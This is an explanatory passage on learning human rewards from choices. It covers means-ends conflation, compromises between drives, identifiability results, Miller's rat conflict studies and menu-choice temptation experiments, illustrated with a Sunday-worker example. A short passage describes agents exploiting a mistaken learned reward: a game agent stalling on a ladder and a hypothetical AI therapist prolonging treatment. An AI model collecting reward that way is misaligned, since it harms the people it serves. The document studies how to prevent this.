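But people may use future reward in another way, with a milder result. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider people who judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, called its advantage. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. An agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward still behaves optimally. In the three-state example,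 staying at the instrumental goal would score about −1.97 per step, so the agent would move on. Errors in a learned advantage can make the agent behave suboptimally if they let it collect positive scores by going round in a loop.

It is uncertain how often the trap occurs outside the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say their result on slight conflation covers only that example, and that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect trouble where high-reward states are hard to revisit and where the agent can easily keep returning to a state with high value but low reward.

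Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, fits this description. In experiments that Borja Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, an agent trained on a learned reward stopped at the top rung and stayed there. This is real evidence of the error, though it comes from a game. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and none once the patient is cured and leaves, so it might keep prescribing one-minute exercises. They admit that a well-meaning provider would notice and correct this, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step.

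Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting the reward and the value as separate functions. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed that it could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side, so they made different choices between pairs of clips. The method recovered the same reward from both people, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the values then cancelled. But the choices came from the same kind of model that the program was fitting, so this test doesn't show how well the method would work with real people.

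### One end or two

When a program treats a means as an end, the person has one end and the agent stops before reaching it. Someone playing Montezuma's Revenge climbs the ladder to get the key, and would skip the ladder if the key were on the floor. In a compromise, the person has two ends that conflict. The worker's three hours don't lead to a later state where she gets everything she wants.

The errors also show up under different conditions. An agent that treats means as ends can fail in the same environment that produced the data, even if the person's wishes haven't changed, because it finds a way to collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. Engineers can discover this problem by letting the agent run and watching where it stops. But a trial of the worker's assistant at a pressure of 6 would reveal no problem, because the assistant reserves the right number of hours every Sunday until the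 manager changes the policy.

A separate value function doesn't solve the worker's problem if both of her drives are satisfied on the Sunday itself. If she feels relief while answering messages and misses her family at the same time, her choices contain no anticipated reward for the program to separate out, so it would still learn a peak at three hours.

### Both errors in one dataset

Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) list the conflation of means and ends separately from another difficulty, that people may base their choices on conditions the program doesn't represent. The worker's choices could involve both. Suppose her pull of 6 per hour has two sources: a better chance of a promotion, worth 4 to her, and relief from her unease about unanswered messages, worth 2. The total is still 6x − x², and a program that knows only the hours learns a preference for three hours.

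Engineers might correct for the promotion by asking her to compare Sundays that leave her with the same chance of getting it. The promotion then cancels out, and what remains is

2x − x² = 1 − (x − 1)²

The program no longer treats work for the promotion as an end, but it still records a compromise as a preference, now for one hour of Sunday work. Once she has the promotion, the assistant correctly reserves one hour instead of three. If a colleague then takes over her messages, she wants no Sunday work, but the assistant still reserves the hour, which leaves her worse off by 1.

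Suppose the engineers instead record how uneasy she feels, collect Sundays on which her unease varies, and make no allowance for the promotion. The program can learn to drop the 2 per hour when a colleague takes over her messages. But even after her promotion, it still counts the 4 per hour as a reward for working. The assistant reserves two hours, which leaves her 4 worse off.

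## Check whether the data could tell the two apart

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. Data from the worker's usual Sundays can identify the gap between her scores for three hours and four, but not whether the three hours are a compromise. Identifiability depends on what the engineers record and assume, so they can check it before training.

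### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Shifting and stretching the scores are not the only harmless changes to a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a much larger family, now called potential shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the person moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The best behaviour stays the same.

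For example, suppose a woman walks from home to the office and can stop at a café on the way. The café has a potential of 10, home and the office have a potential of 0, and γ is 1. Arriving at the café adds 10 to her reward and leaving subtracts 10, so every complete walk has the same total as before. A program that learned this reward would predict her route correctly, but an engineer who read the scores might think she loves the café.

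Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other change except rescaling may alter the best behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) describes all the changes that leave the best behaviour in a given task intact.

Knox and colleagues found that an agent can safely treat the exact advantage as its reward. Potential shaping explains why, since the advantage is the true reward shaped with each state's value as its potential. The conflated reward of Marklund and colleagues, however, adds part of a state's value at every step and never subtracts it when the agent leaves, so an agent can gain by staying where it is.

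For people who follow an exponential choice rule like that of Jeon and colleagues and also plan ahead, the remaining ambiguity has an exact form. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a 2021 theorem by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch: choose any value for each state, and exactly one reward gives both those values and the observed behaviour. If each Sunday is a separate choice and β = 1, the formula reduces to

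r(x) = ln P(x) + v

where P(x) is how often she works x hours and v can be any number. She works three hours with probability 0.564 and two hours with probability 0.208, and the logarithms of these are −0.57 and −1.57. Setting v to 9.57 gives rewards of 9 and 8, as in the compromise. Setting it to 0.57 gives 0 and −1, as in the liking for three hours.

### Behaviour doesn't separate wants from planning

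So far the worker has picked better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming this. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Their argument runs as follows:

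1. An observer sees only behaviour, which the reward and the planner produce together.
2. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that behaviour. One such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.
3. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.
4. An observer might respond by choosing the simplest pair of reward and planner, where simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.
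5. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
6. The sensible pair is probably more complicated, because it has to include a great deal of detail about human biases.
7. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't lead the observer to the sensible pair.

Three absurd accounts fit the worker's behaviour. She may want nothing and work three hours by reflex. She may want to do exactly what she does in each situation. Or she may want the opposite of what she does and always pick the option she wants least. Each account adds only a line or two to a description of her behaviour, and any account that fits must contain that description in some form.

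The test for a compromise can fail for the same reason. Suppose her hours rise from three to five when the pressure rises from 6 to 10. The three hours may have been a compromise, or she may have a terminal preference for three hours and a tendency to overwork under stress, which would make the extra two hours a mistake. In the first case her assistant should reserve five hours, and in the second it should help her stop at three. Observing her at more levels of pressure wouldn't show which explanation is right, because an observer can always adjust the supposed tendency to overwork to fit the data.

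The sixth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it with an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to give the size of this effect for wine, chocolate and everything else. A critic can reply that any complete description of the person's behaviour already contains those facts. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that someone still has to decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and that people from different cultures decide this differently. What counts as simplest also depends on the programming language, so their results hold only for languages they consider reasonable.

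The case for the third absurd account doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, a pair with the opposite reward would be almost as simple.

### What modest assumptions restore

The usual reply is that people are not arbitrary planners, and that modest assumptions about them recover much of what is lost. Armstrong and Mindermann also hope this is true. They point out that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

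The exponential choice rule with a positive β is an assumption of this kind. It excludes a worker who wants nothing, because she would choose each of the seven options 14% of the time. It also excludes a worker who always picks the worst option. If the engineers know β, they can identify the reward in one context up to an additive constant. If they know only that β is positive, they can't identify the reward's scale either.

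But the assumption can be wrong. The rule treats mistakes as random slips, so a program that uses it will infer that someone who gives in to the same temptation every evening wants to give in. It will also attribute the worker's overwork under stress to what she wants. What she says on a calm day about the extra hours would be useful evidence.

### Split the reward into drives and weights

Suppose the worker does choose by the exponential rule, with β = 1. Her reward for x hours in context c can be written as a sum of drives times trade-off weights:

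R(x, c) = w₁(c)·d₁(x) + w₂(c)·d₂(x) + … + wₙ(c)·dₙ(x)

Each d is one drive's score for x hours, and each w is how heavily that drive counts in context c. The weight includes the strength of the incentive. On a usual Sunday both of her weights are 1 and her drives are 6x and −x². If the pressure doubles, w₁ becomes 2.

Data from one context can determine only the sum of the two parts. The worker's usual Sundays show that the total is 6x − x² plus some constant. That total could come from 6x and −x², from 10x and −4x − x², or from a terminal preference for three hours alone.

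Now suppose the pressure doubles for a few months, and her choices in that period follow 12x − x². If the engineers know that it doubled and that nothing else changed, they have two equations:

d₁ + d₂ = 6x − x²

2d₁ + d₂ = 12x − x²

Subtracting the first from the second gives d₁ = 6x, which leaves d₂ = −x². Without pressure only −x² remains, so she would want no Sunday work. Her choices determine each total, and therefore each drive, only up to a constant. The constants don't affect her hours, but they would matter if she were choosing between two managers.

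The method extends to any number of drives if the weights are known and vary independently, and there are at least as many contexts as drives. The weights don't vary independently if the pressure and her reluctance to leave her family both double, as they did with the busy season and the new baby. The second total is then 12x − 2x², twice the first, so it provides no new information about the drives.

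Knowing the weights is the hard part. Suppose the engineers see the same choices but believe the pressure tripled. The second equation becomes 3d₁ + d₂ = 12x − x², which gives d₁ = 3x and d₂ = 3x − x². On this account only half of her usual pull towards work comes from her employer, and without pressure she would want 1.5 hours. Other beliefs about the change give other answers:

| Assumed rise in pressure | Drive from the pressure | Remaining drive | Hours she would want without pressure |
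| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 12x | −6x − x² | 0 |
| 2 times | 6x | −x² | 0 |
| 3 times | 3x | 3x − x² | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 2x | 4x − x² | 2 |
| 7 times | x | 5x − x² | 2.5 |

Every row fits all her choices in both contexts. The larger the assumed rise, the more she appears to want three hours even without the pressure. If the pressure really doubled but the engineers believe it tripled, the assistant will reserve 1.5 hours after the pressure ends, giving her a loss of 2.25. That is still much better than the loss of 9 from an assistant that treats three hours as a terminal preference.

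More contexts don't help if their weights are unknown. Suppose the pressure rises again and her choices follow 18x − x². The engineers who believed in doubling can say that the pressure is now three times its usual level, while the others can say five times. In general, you can replace the drives with mixtures of them and adjust the weights to get exactly the same fit, as long as the mixing can be undone.

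A little outside knowledge can still be enough to tell the two apart. If her choices on some Sundays follow −x², the engineers who believed in tripling must give the pressure a weight of −1, which would mean that her manager's attention now makes her want to work less. If they are confident that it never does, they can reject their account. Better still, if they know that the pressure was absent on those Sundays, they can infer the remaining drive directly from her choices.

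The subtraction also assumes that she is equally consistent in both contexts. If higher pressure doubles her consistency, β, her choices will appear to follow 24x − 2x². A program that ignores this will attribute 18x − x² to the pressure and −12x to the other drive. It will then predict that she does no Sunday work at half the usual pressure, when she would want to work for an hour and a half.

### What several environments can settle

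*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies the mathematical setting closest to the worker's case. A person faces a series of tasks, and in each she maximises the sum of a fixed intrinsic reward and a task reward that the program knows. In one example, the task reward is for parking a car, and the intrinsic reward covers things like leaving room for the neighbouring cars.

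If the program can choose the tasks, it can find the intrinsic reward to any accuracy. It offers the person a choice between staying in a state and moving to a reference state worth 0, with a known bonus or penalty for staying. If she stays, her intrinsic reward plus the bonus must be at least 0. The program then picks a new bonus that splits the remaining range in half. For a reward between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate it to within 0.01. Each demonstration shows what she would do from every state, so the program can search all the states at once.

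The guarantee is weaker if the program can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown components of the reward and ε is the loss that counts as a mistake. On some sequences of tasks, any algorithm will make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. But an algorithm can stop making mistakes without having learned the reward, for example by copying the first demonstration when every task is the same.

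The options must also differ in the feature the person may have a preference about. If the worker spends all of Sunday at home whether or not she is working, offering her a bonus for extra hours won't show how much she likes being at home. The theorems also assume that the person acts optimally and that the program has the exact task reward. If the program has the wrong task reward, the problem in the table above returns.

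Rolland and colleagues study several experts who share one reward but live in different environments or discount the future differently. Engineers can run their test before looking at any behaviour, as long as they know the transition probabilities, which describe how actions lead from one state to another. They build a matrix from these probabilities and the discount factors. With two experts and S states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2S − 1 (the rank is the number of columns that carry independent information). The test succeeded in all 100 trials on random environments with 18 states. It also succeeded on a 100-cell grid, both when the experts' moves went wrong at different rates and when only their discount factors differed.

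Variation of this kind helps to separate means from ends but is less useful for compromises, because workers under pressures of 6 and 12 don't share one reward for hours of work. Engineers can restore a shared reward by including the pressure in the state. But the worker's hours don't affect the pressure, and Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be fully identified, with any number of experts, when part of the state changes independently of everything else. Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless, such as not knowing a constant added to every option at one level of pressure.

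An assistant doesn't always need to identify the reward fully. A second rank test shows whether every reward that fits the observed experts would also produce optimal behaviour in a particular new environment. In a simulated grid with wind, the reward was not identifiable, but data from four experts who had faced different winds was enough to train an agent that behaved optimally under a new wind. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552, but identification required rank 799. The reward became identifiable once Rolland and colleagues restricted it to a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and new investment. The simulated experts followed the assumed choice rule exactly, so these results don't show how well the tests would work with people.

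### Sparse, low-rank and feasible reward sets

When neither the drives nor the weights are known, a program can look for the simplest explanation. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) do this for rewards that change over time. Their sparse method finds the reward with the fewest changes, and their low-rank method looks for the smallest number of features that can produce all the observed rewards when mixed in different proportions. They point out that infinitely many sets of features fit equally well, and they had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

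Counting the features is still useful. If the worker simply likes three hours, her reward is the same at every pressure, and one feature is enough. If her rewards are 6x − x² and 12x − x², rescaling a single feature can't produce both. The engineers can then conclude that something about her reward changed, even if they can't name the drives. They would miss the compromise if both of her drives doubled.

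Favoring explanations with few reward changes can also hide a compromise when data are scarce. In a simulated five-by-five grid, Shehab and colleagues changed the reward five times over 50 steps. Their method found about one change on average from 200,000 recorded runs and three or four from a million, and it needed eight million to find all five reliably. It never found more than five. The worker has only seven options and her hours double from three to six, so a few Sundays would be enough to show the difference. But a small shift could go undetected, and the program would then record a compromise as a fixed preference.

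Another approach is to keep every reward consistent with the data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with several imperfect demonstrators and an upper limit on how far each one falls short of the best behaviour. They keep every reward that satisfies all these limits, and this set can only shrink as they add demonstrators. In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one. Under the reward chosen from the set, the truly best behaviour fell short of the apparent best by 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20, while the gap under a standard method stayed near 0.55.

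For the worker, whether both explanations stay in the set depends on the limits the engineers choose. Suppose they treat her five hours at a pressure of 10 as a poor attempt at working three. Under the reward −(x − 3)², five hours scores 4 below the best, so a limit of 4 or more keeps the liking for three hours in the set. A lower limit wrongly rules it out if she really does like three hours and overworks under stress. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may not be available, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually. They also assume that all the demonstrators share one reward, so their method doesn't separate drives whose weights change.

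### A checklist for a dataset

1. List the drives that could be pulling on the choice, and check that the data record the strength of the incentive behind each one.
2. Make a table of the weights, with a row for each context and a column for each drive. If its rank is lower than the number of drives, the data cannot separate them all.
3. Find out how the weights were measured. If someone guessed that the pressure doubled, repeat the calculation with a factor of 1.5 and a factor of 3.
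4. Check that the options differ in what each drive responds to.
5. Write down what the model assumes about mistakes, and consider whether people become more careless, more careful or more stressed when the incentive changes.
6. Fit both explanations and compare their predictions in the contexts where the system will be used. If they disagree there, collect choices that separate them before relying on either.

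## Collect choices that separate the two

The engineers can't tell from the worker's usual Sundays whether her three hours are a compromise, so they need to see her choose under other conditions. Psychologists have had the same problem with animals. A hungry rat that was once shocked where it eats will often run partway down an alley towards the food and stop. Anyone who saw only this could conclude that the rat prefers the middle of the alley.

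### Rats between food and shock

The encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar* describes how the psychologist Neal Miller explained the stop. He trained hungry rats to run down a short alley for food, then shocked them at the goal. On later trials they stopped partway, farther from the food if the shock had been stronger. In 1944 he proposed that the tendencies to approach and to avoid both grow as the rat nears the goal, but that avoidance grows faster, so the rat stops where the two are equal. Psychologists call each tendency's change with distance a gradient.

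Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let s be the distance from the food in feet:

| Rat | Tendency to approach | Tendency to avoid | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual hunger and shock | 10 − s | 16 − 3s | 3 feet away |
| Stronger shock | 10 − s | 20 − 3s | 5 feet away |
| Greater hunger | 14 − s | 16 − 3s | 1 foot away |

If the worker's three hours are a compromise, they are the same kind of balance, between the pressure and the growing loss of family time.

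The explanation works only if the avoidance gradient is steeper than the approach gradient. If approach were steeper, a rat slightly past the crossing point would run on to the food and a rat slightly short of it would run away, so no rat would settle there.

Judson Brown, another psychologist, measured the two tendencies separately by putting rats in harnesses and recording how hard they pulled. Redd (1966) reviews this work in *Hunger Cues Versus the Passage of Time*. In 1942 Brown found that rats pulled less strongly towards food when they had gone without it for less time. In 1948 he found that a stronger shock made rats pull harder to get away and made the avoidance gradient less steep. Each pull therefore responded to its own incentive, which must be true if the stopping point is a compromise.

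Miller and Doris Kraeling tested the steepness of the gradients in 1952. They trained rats in the conflict in one alley, then tested them in alleys that resembled it to varying degrees. In an identical alley, 23% of the rats reached the food, compared with 37% in a somewhat different one and 70% in the most different one. Fear apparently faded faster than hunger as the surroundings became less familiar. The rats had always learned to approach before they learned to avoid, so Edward Murray and Miller corrected this flaw by training separate groups for each response. They still found that the avoidance gradient was steeper. Their explanation was that a rat's fear depends on being in the place where it learned to be afraid, while its hunger doesn't depend on place.

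Later evidence is mixed. In 1963 Martin and colleagues found that rats pulled harder towards the goal as they neared the crossing point, and less hard when the experimenters forced them past it. Redd counts this in Miller's favour, but if fear simply subtracts from hunger, the pull should fall to zero at the crossing point, not peak there.

Eliot Hearst got the opposite result on steepness. He trained monkeys in a bright light to press a lever to avoid shock and pull a chain for food, then changed the brightness. The food response fell off much more steeply than the avoidance response, and rats showed the same pattern. Training the animals to tell the brightnesses apart made both gradients steeper, but the avoidance gradient was still flatter.

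The shape of a gradient therefore seems to depend on how the animal was trained and on what the experimenter varies. Engineers applying Miller's idea to people should measure how fast approach and avoidance each grow instead of assuming that avoidance always grows faster. They can still use his method of changing hunger or fear and watching whether the stopping point moves.

### Tests for the worker

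The table lists the tests roughly from easiest to hardest to run. The middle column applies if working three hours is purely a compromise, and the last applies if she likes working three hours and doesn't care about the pressure.

| Test | If a compromise | If a liking for three hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask what she would do without the pressure | She says she wouldn't work | She says three hours |
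| Offer to close her work account after three hours | She may want this, even if she rarely works longer | She doesn't mind either way |
| Double the pressure | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove the pressure | 0 hours | 3 hours |
| Offer credit for three hours without the work | She accepts and doesn't work | She declines and works 3 hours |
| Double both the pressure and her reluctance | 3 hours, chosen over 4 with probability 0.88 | 3 hours, chosen over 4 with probability 0.73 |

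Asking takes a minute, but removing the pressure requires her manager to give something up. Results can also fall between the two columns. If doubling the pressure moves her to 4.5 hours, she is probably trading off her drives and also likes three hours, and the strength of that liking, m, is 1.

The offer of credit satisfies both drives by letting her have a free Sunday while her employer treats her as having worked for three hours. Under the compromise this scores 18, against 9 for her usual Sunday, so she will almost certainly take it. If she likes the work itself, she loses 9 by accepting. The offer has to apply only to Sundays without work, because credit she got whatever she did would add the same 18 to every option and her hours wouldn't change.

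Paying a bonus for Sunday work can't replace raising the pressure, because it doesn't separate the two explanations. Suppose the engineers pay her a bonus worth 6 per hour. If she is compromising, her score becomes 12x − x², which peaks at six hours. If she likes three hours but also likes money, her score is 6x − (x − 3)², which also peaks at six hours. The two scores differ only by a constant, with or without the bonus, so the engineers have to change the incentive they suspect.

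Doubling the pressure is a weaker test for a similar reason. She might not have cared about her manager's attention at its usual level but start to care when it doubles. Removing the pressure avoids this problem, because her hours will fall only if the existing pressure was keeping them high.

Hesitation is a clue that a choice involves some conflict, but it doesn't identify the drives behind it. Dewey (2007), in *Motivational Conflicts*, suggests offering a peanut to a half-tame squirrel, which will probably go back and forth between the food and safety. But he also describes a shopper who hesitates because he can afford only one of several attractive things. The kind of conflict also seems to affect how quickly people choose. *Miller (1944) revisited* (2011) reports three joystick experiments with 291 people, who moved more slowly in conflicts about avoiding undesirable things than in conflicts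 about approaching desirable ones.

### Use three contexts to predict a fourth

Someone can always explain a change in the worker's hours by saying that her liking changes with the context. Perhaps she likes long Sundays at her desk when the office is busy and short ones when her family needs her. To test this account against the compromise, the engineers can observe her in three contexts and predict what she will do in a fourth:

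| Pressure p | Weight on family time k | Compromise | Liking that shifts with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 1 | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 12 | 2 | 3 hours | No prediction |

If the engineers know how far each weight moved, the compromise explanation predicts 12/(2 × 2) = 3 hours in the last row before anyone sees the result. A liking that can shift would fit any result, so a result of three hours would give that explanation little support.

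Someone who thinks her liking itself shifts could add a rule for how it shifts. Doubling the pressure added three hours and doubling her reluctance took away an hour and a half, so perhaps doing both leaves her at 4.5 hours. This rule can be tested, because one Sunday schedule can count against it. A different rule might be that the two changes multiply her hours by 2 and by ½, which gives three. The compromise explanation also predicts three hours, so the engineers have to look at how firmly she chooses them.

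With p = 12 and k = 2, three hours score 18 and four hours score 16. Both pulls are twice as strong as before, so the difference is 2 instead of 1, and she should pick three hours over four with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73. A rule that covers only her favourite number of hours doesn't predict this change.

Pressure might also make her more careful, and so more consistent in her choices. The engineers can check this in the context where only the pressure doubled. Six hours scores 36 there and seven scores 35, so she should pick six with the usual probability of 0.73. If she picks it 88% of the time, the pressure has probably made her more consistent.

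### Why small changes are expensive

Suppose the manager will let the engineers raise the pressure only from 6 to 7. Under the compromise, her best Sunday moves from 3 hours to 3.5, so they ask her to choose between the two. If she is compromising, the options score 12 and 12.25, and she picks 3.5 hours with probability 0.56. If she likes 3 hours and doesn't care about the pressure, they score 0 and −0.25, and the probability is 0.44.

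Suppose the engineers want evidence of 20 to 1, meaning that her choices are 20 times as probable under the true explanation as under the other. If the true explanation is the compromise, the calculation goes like this:

1. Each choice of 3.5 hours adds 0.25 to the logarithm of the odds, and each choice of 3 hours subtracts 0.25.
2. The average gain per comparison is (0.562 − 0.438) × 0.25, or about 0.031.
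3. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0.
4. They therefore need about 3.0/0.031, or 96 comparisons.

If each comparison were a real Sunday, 96 comparisons would take almost two years. Even then, the evidence would be 20 to 1 only on average (on the logarithmic scale), and it would be weaker than that in roughly half of such experiments. Asking her the same question 96 times in an afternoon wouldn't work either, because she would remember her answer.

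Larger changes make the test much cheaper:

| New pressure | Options compared | Chance she picks the longer, if a compromise | The same, if a liking | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3 or 3.5 hours | 0.56 | 0.44 | 96 |
| 8 | 3 or 4 hours | 0.73 | 0.27 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 or 4.5 hours | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 or 6 hours | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

If the model is right, one comparison at double the pressure gives evidence of about 8,000 to 1. A few repeats would still be wise, since she might misread the question. For small changes in pressure, the number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the change. A pressure of 6.5, for example, would take about 1,500.

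The engineers would need far fewer comparisons if they chose options that better separate the two explanations. At a pressure of 7, they could ask her to choose between two hours and five. If she is compromising, both options now score 10, so she picks two hours half the time. If she prefers three hours, she still picks two hours 95% of the time, as she did at a pressure of 6. The engineers would then need about four comparisons if she is compromising and about six if she isn't.

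This shortcut relies on the shape of her score far from three hours, where she rarely chooses and the engineers know least. They should therefore first offer her the same pair at the usual pressure and check that she picks two hours about 95% of the time. The test of firmness at (12, 2) has no such shortcut, since distinguishing 0.88 from 0.73 takes about 45 comparisons of three hours against four.

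### Offer a choice between menus

Economists can detect an opposing drive without changing its strength by letting people choose which options they will face later. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give the example of a woman who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger by noon. If she has no trouble with temptation, she will be equally happy with a vegetarian restaurant or one that also serves hamburgers, because she can order the vegetarian dish at either. If she prefers the vegetarian restaurant, hamburgers must tempt her.

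Her preferences among three menus also show whether she expects to resist:

- If she ranks the vegetarian menu above the mixed menu, and the mixed menu above the hamburger menu, she expects to resist the hamburger but would find it unpleasant.
- If she ranks the mixed menu no higher than the hamburger menu, she expects to give in.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that a mixed menu never ranks above the better of the two menus it combines or below the worse one. Together with more standard assumptions about rational choice, this implies that she values a menu A by

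U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the options on the menu. Here u measures what she wants when she can commit in advance, and v measures how tempting each option is. At lunch she chooses the option with the highest u + v, which Gul and Pesendorfer describe as a compromise. The last term subtracts the temptation of the most tempting option, so she pays for resisting a hamburger even though she doesn't eat it.

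The worker fits this model if she would rather be without the urge to answer messages. Let u(x) = −x² for the lost family time and v(x) = 6x for the urge. On the day she still maximises 6x − x². Her values for three menus are:

| What her work account allows | Hours she works | Value of the menu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three hours only | 3 | −9 |
| Three hours or six | 3 | 9 − 36 = −27 |
| Six hours only | 6 | −36 |

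She works three hours whether or not six are available, but having the option to work six makes her 18 worse off. If the engineers could measure this loss, they could divide it by the three extra hours to recover the pull of 6 per hour. They can learn only the sum of u and v from her Sunday choices alone, but they can use choices between menus to separate the two.

A wish for a smaller menu is much stronger evidence of a compromise than its absence is of a terminal preference. If the worker weighs her standing against her family and is content to do so, both considerations belong in u and v is zero. She is still compromising, but she would gain no more from having her account closed after three hours than someone who likes three hours would. Because the menu test detects drives that people would rather not have to resist, it also helps with the question of endorsement.

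The offer must also be private. If her employer knows that the company shut her account, she has an excuse for not answering, so she feels less pressure to do so. She might then accept the offer just to get that excuse, even if she felt no temptation.

The model leaves out some kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptations might come and go at random, or might add up, so that a menu with three desserts is harder to face than a menu with one. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that the assumption about mixed menus is too restrictive. *Menu-Dependent Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2015) proposes that tempting options weaken self-control. The worker might then choose three hours over four when these are her only options, but four over three when six is also possible. A reward model trained on pairs would not capture this reversal,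 so engineers should include some choices from longer lists.

### An experiment with gossip

People who want to remove a temptation usually do so if they can, which makes it hard to observe them facing it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, solved this with a lottery. She recruited 120 people at New York University and asked each to write down a strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, which became the temptation.

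The participants then had a dull task. For 45 minutes they watched a four-digit number that changed every second, and at five random moments they had to type the last number they had seen, for $2 per correct answer. They ranked three arrangements:

- They couldn't read the story and would receive payment for all five answers.
- They would see the story and receive payment for only four of the answers.
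- They could decide during the task whether to read it.

Half the time, the computer let a participant decide during the task, regardless of how she had ranked the arrangements. Otherwise, it picked an arrangement at random, with better odds for those she had ranked higher. This gave people a reason to rank honestly. It also meant that many who had asked for the story to be out of reach had to do the task with it available.

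Forty-three people, or 36%, ranked having no access to the story first, deciding later second, and seeing the story last. This is the ranking of someone who expects to resist and would rather not have to. Random rankings would produce it 8% of the time. Only 2.5% gave the ranking of someone who expects to give in. When Toussaert also accounted for what people would pay to get a higher-ranked arrangement, the first group fell from 36% to 23%.

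Of these 43 people, 27 had to face the choice, and only one read the story. A quarter of the other participants who had the choice read it. The rankings of the 26 who didn't read it suggest that many were interested and were holding back, but an observer who saw only the task could easily have concluded that they weren't interested.

A person who expects to give in sometimes, and to feel no temptation the rest of the time, would also put deciding later in the middle of the ranking. Toussaert tested this explanation by asking participants to guess whether someone with the same ranking would read the story. Only one of the 43 guessed yes, so occasional lapses don't explain the result well.

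The evidence that resisting took effort is weaker. Among people who couldn't read the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who could. When adjusted for people's rankings, the difference was about the same size but only marginally significant, and Toussaert warns that the experiment was too small to measure such differences well.

People also placed little value on commitment. Of the 43, 58% would give up some money or time to get their first choice instead of their second, and the average value was 14 cents. According to *Temptation and Self Control*, lecture slides from Columbia University, there is not much evidence of demand for commitment outside the laboratory, apart from informal devices such as New Year's resolutions and joining a gym. So the engineers learn very little if the worker turns down an app that locks her account, but if she asks for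 one, they have good reason to think that something pulls her towards longer hours.

### Ask, but check the answers

People can report a conflict that doesn't show in their choices, and they can predict their own behavior fairly well. About three quarters of Toussaert's participants who faced the choice behaved as their guesses implied. But nearly half of the 16 who read the story had expected not to.

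If people are paid for accurately predicting their own choices, someone who predicts that she won't read a story has another reason not to read it. Toussaert therefore paid participants for guesses about a similar participant instead. These guesses matched what people said about themselves in 91 of 102 cases, excluding those who were unsure.

The worker's engineers could use this idea. If the assistant belongs to her employer, saying that she enjoys Sunday work may help her standing, so her answer is subject to the same pressure as her hours. They could instead ask how many hours a colleague in her position would work if nobody noticed. They could also have an outsider collect the answers and promise that the company will see only totals. Neither method is reliable if she has told herself for years that she likes the work, so the engineers also need to check her answers against what happens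 when the pressure changes.

### When the test changes the person

The tests assume that an experimenter can change one incentive without changing anything else. Research on rats shows how this can fail. One study found that alcohol reduced avoidance in rats that had to choose between approaching food and avoiding shock, which suggested that it could remove fear and leave hunger intact. Redd reports that when Charles Noblin repeated the idea, drunk rats ran in whatever direction he placed them, regardless of their training, so alcohol had disrupted their behaviour generally.

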